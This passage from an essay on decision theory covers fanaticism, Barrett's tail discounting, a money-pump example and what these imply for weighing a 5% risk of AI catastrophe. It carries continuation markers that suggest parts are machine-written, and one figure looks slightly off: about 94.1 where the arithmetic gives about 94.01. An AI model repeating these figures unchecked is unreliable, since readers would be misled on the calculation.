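| Rightie + Leftie | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 | … |

The second row is better by two lives everywhere, even though we added the same thing to two equally good prospects. A fanatic can say that the conflict arises only with infinitely many possible outcomes. Barrett answers that we were ignoring the background because we can't affect it, and that this reason applies just as well when there are infinitely many outcomes.

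Barrett concludes that there is little reason to accept fanaticism, though he does not claim that any theory is wholly satisfactory. He leans towards the baseline version of tail discounting and accepts that it sometimes violates stochastic dominance. Because the baseline can move, this version can also lead you to pay to end up where you started. Suppose you have $1,000,000 and may ignore probabilities of up to 5%. You pay a little to trade it for $50 and a 95% chance of the million, ignoring the 5% risk. From this new baseline, you pay again for $100 and a 90% chance. Returning to the sure million would now raise your chance of getting it by ten percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so you pay a third time. A government that treated each year's level of AI risk as the new status quo could make the same mistake. The version of discounting that best fits our intuitions about Pascal's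 mugging is therefore one of the most vulnerable to splitting over time.

One response is to trust formal theories less. A reply to Beckstead and Thomas, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), argues that we can set decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox, as people have done for most of history. This may be sensible advice about the devil's trades, but it helps less with a 5% risk of extinction, where the probability is ordinary and only the stakes are huge, and where two officials might disagree about whether decision theory has broken down.

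### What follows for AI

Someone who accepts that AI catastrophe has a total probability of 5% can't dismiss it on the grounds that each pathway is improbable. That reasoning compares each pathway with a threshold separately, and rules that do this lead to contradictory conclusions about the same decision, depending on how the risk is divided.

None of this is evidence that the total is 5%. A sceptic who puts it at 0.01% can ignore the risk without splitting it, because the whole risk is already below our threshold. Changing the sceptic's mind would require arguments about how AI systems behave and how well their developers control them.

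A high total risk also doesn't show that a particular project is worth funding. The safety programme was worth giving up one unit of a safe future's value because it halved the risk. If it had reduced the risk only from 5% to 4.99%, its expected utility would have been about 94.1, compared with 95 for doing nothing. It is worth funding only if it brings the risk down to about 4%, and a programme that sped up the development of dangerous systems might not reduce the risk at all.

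People who fund the programme also don't have to accept fanaticism. The programme lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, and the calculation works with utilities between 0 and 100. These funders can still refuse Pascal's mugger and turn down a project with a one in a trillion chance of creating a vast number of happy lives.

They may still disagree about smaller contributions. If a donor lowers a 5% risk by 1 in 10 billion, the reduction counts under expected utility theory and, in most circumstances, under ordinary tail discounting. Under Barrett's preferred version, it counts only as a tiebreaker, even if he and the donor agree about every probability.
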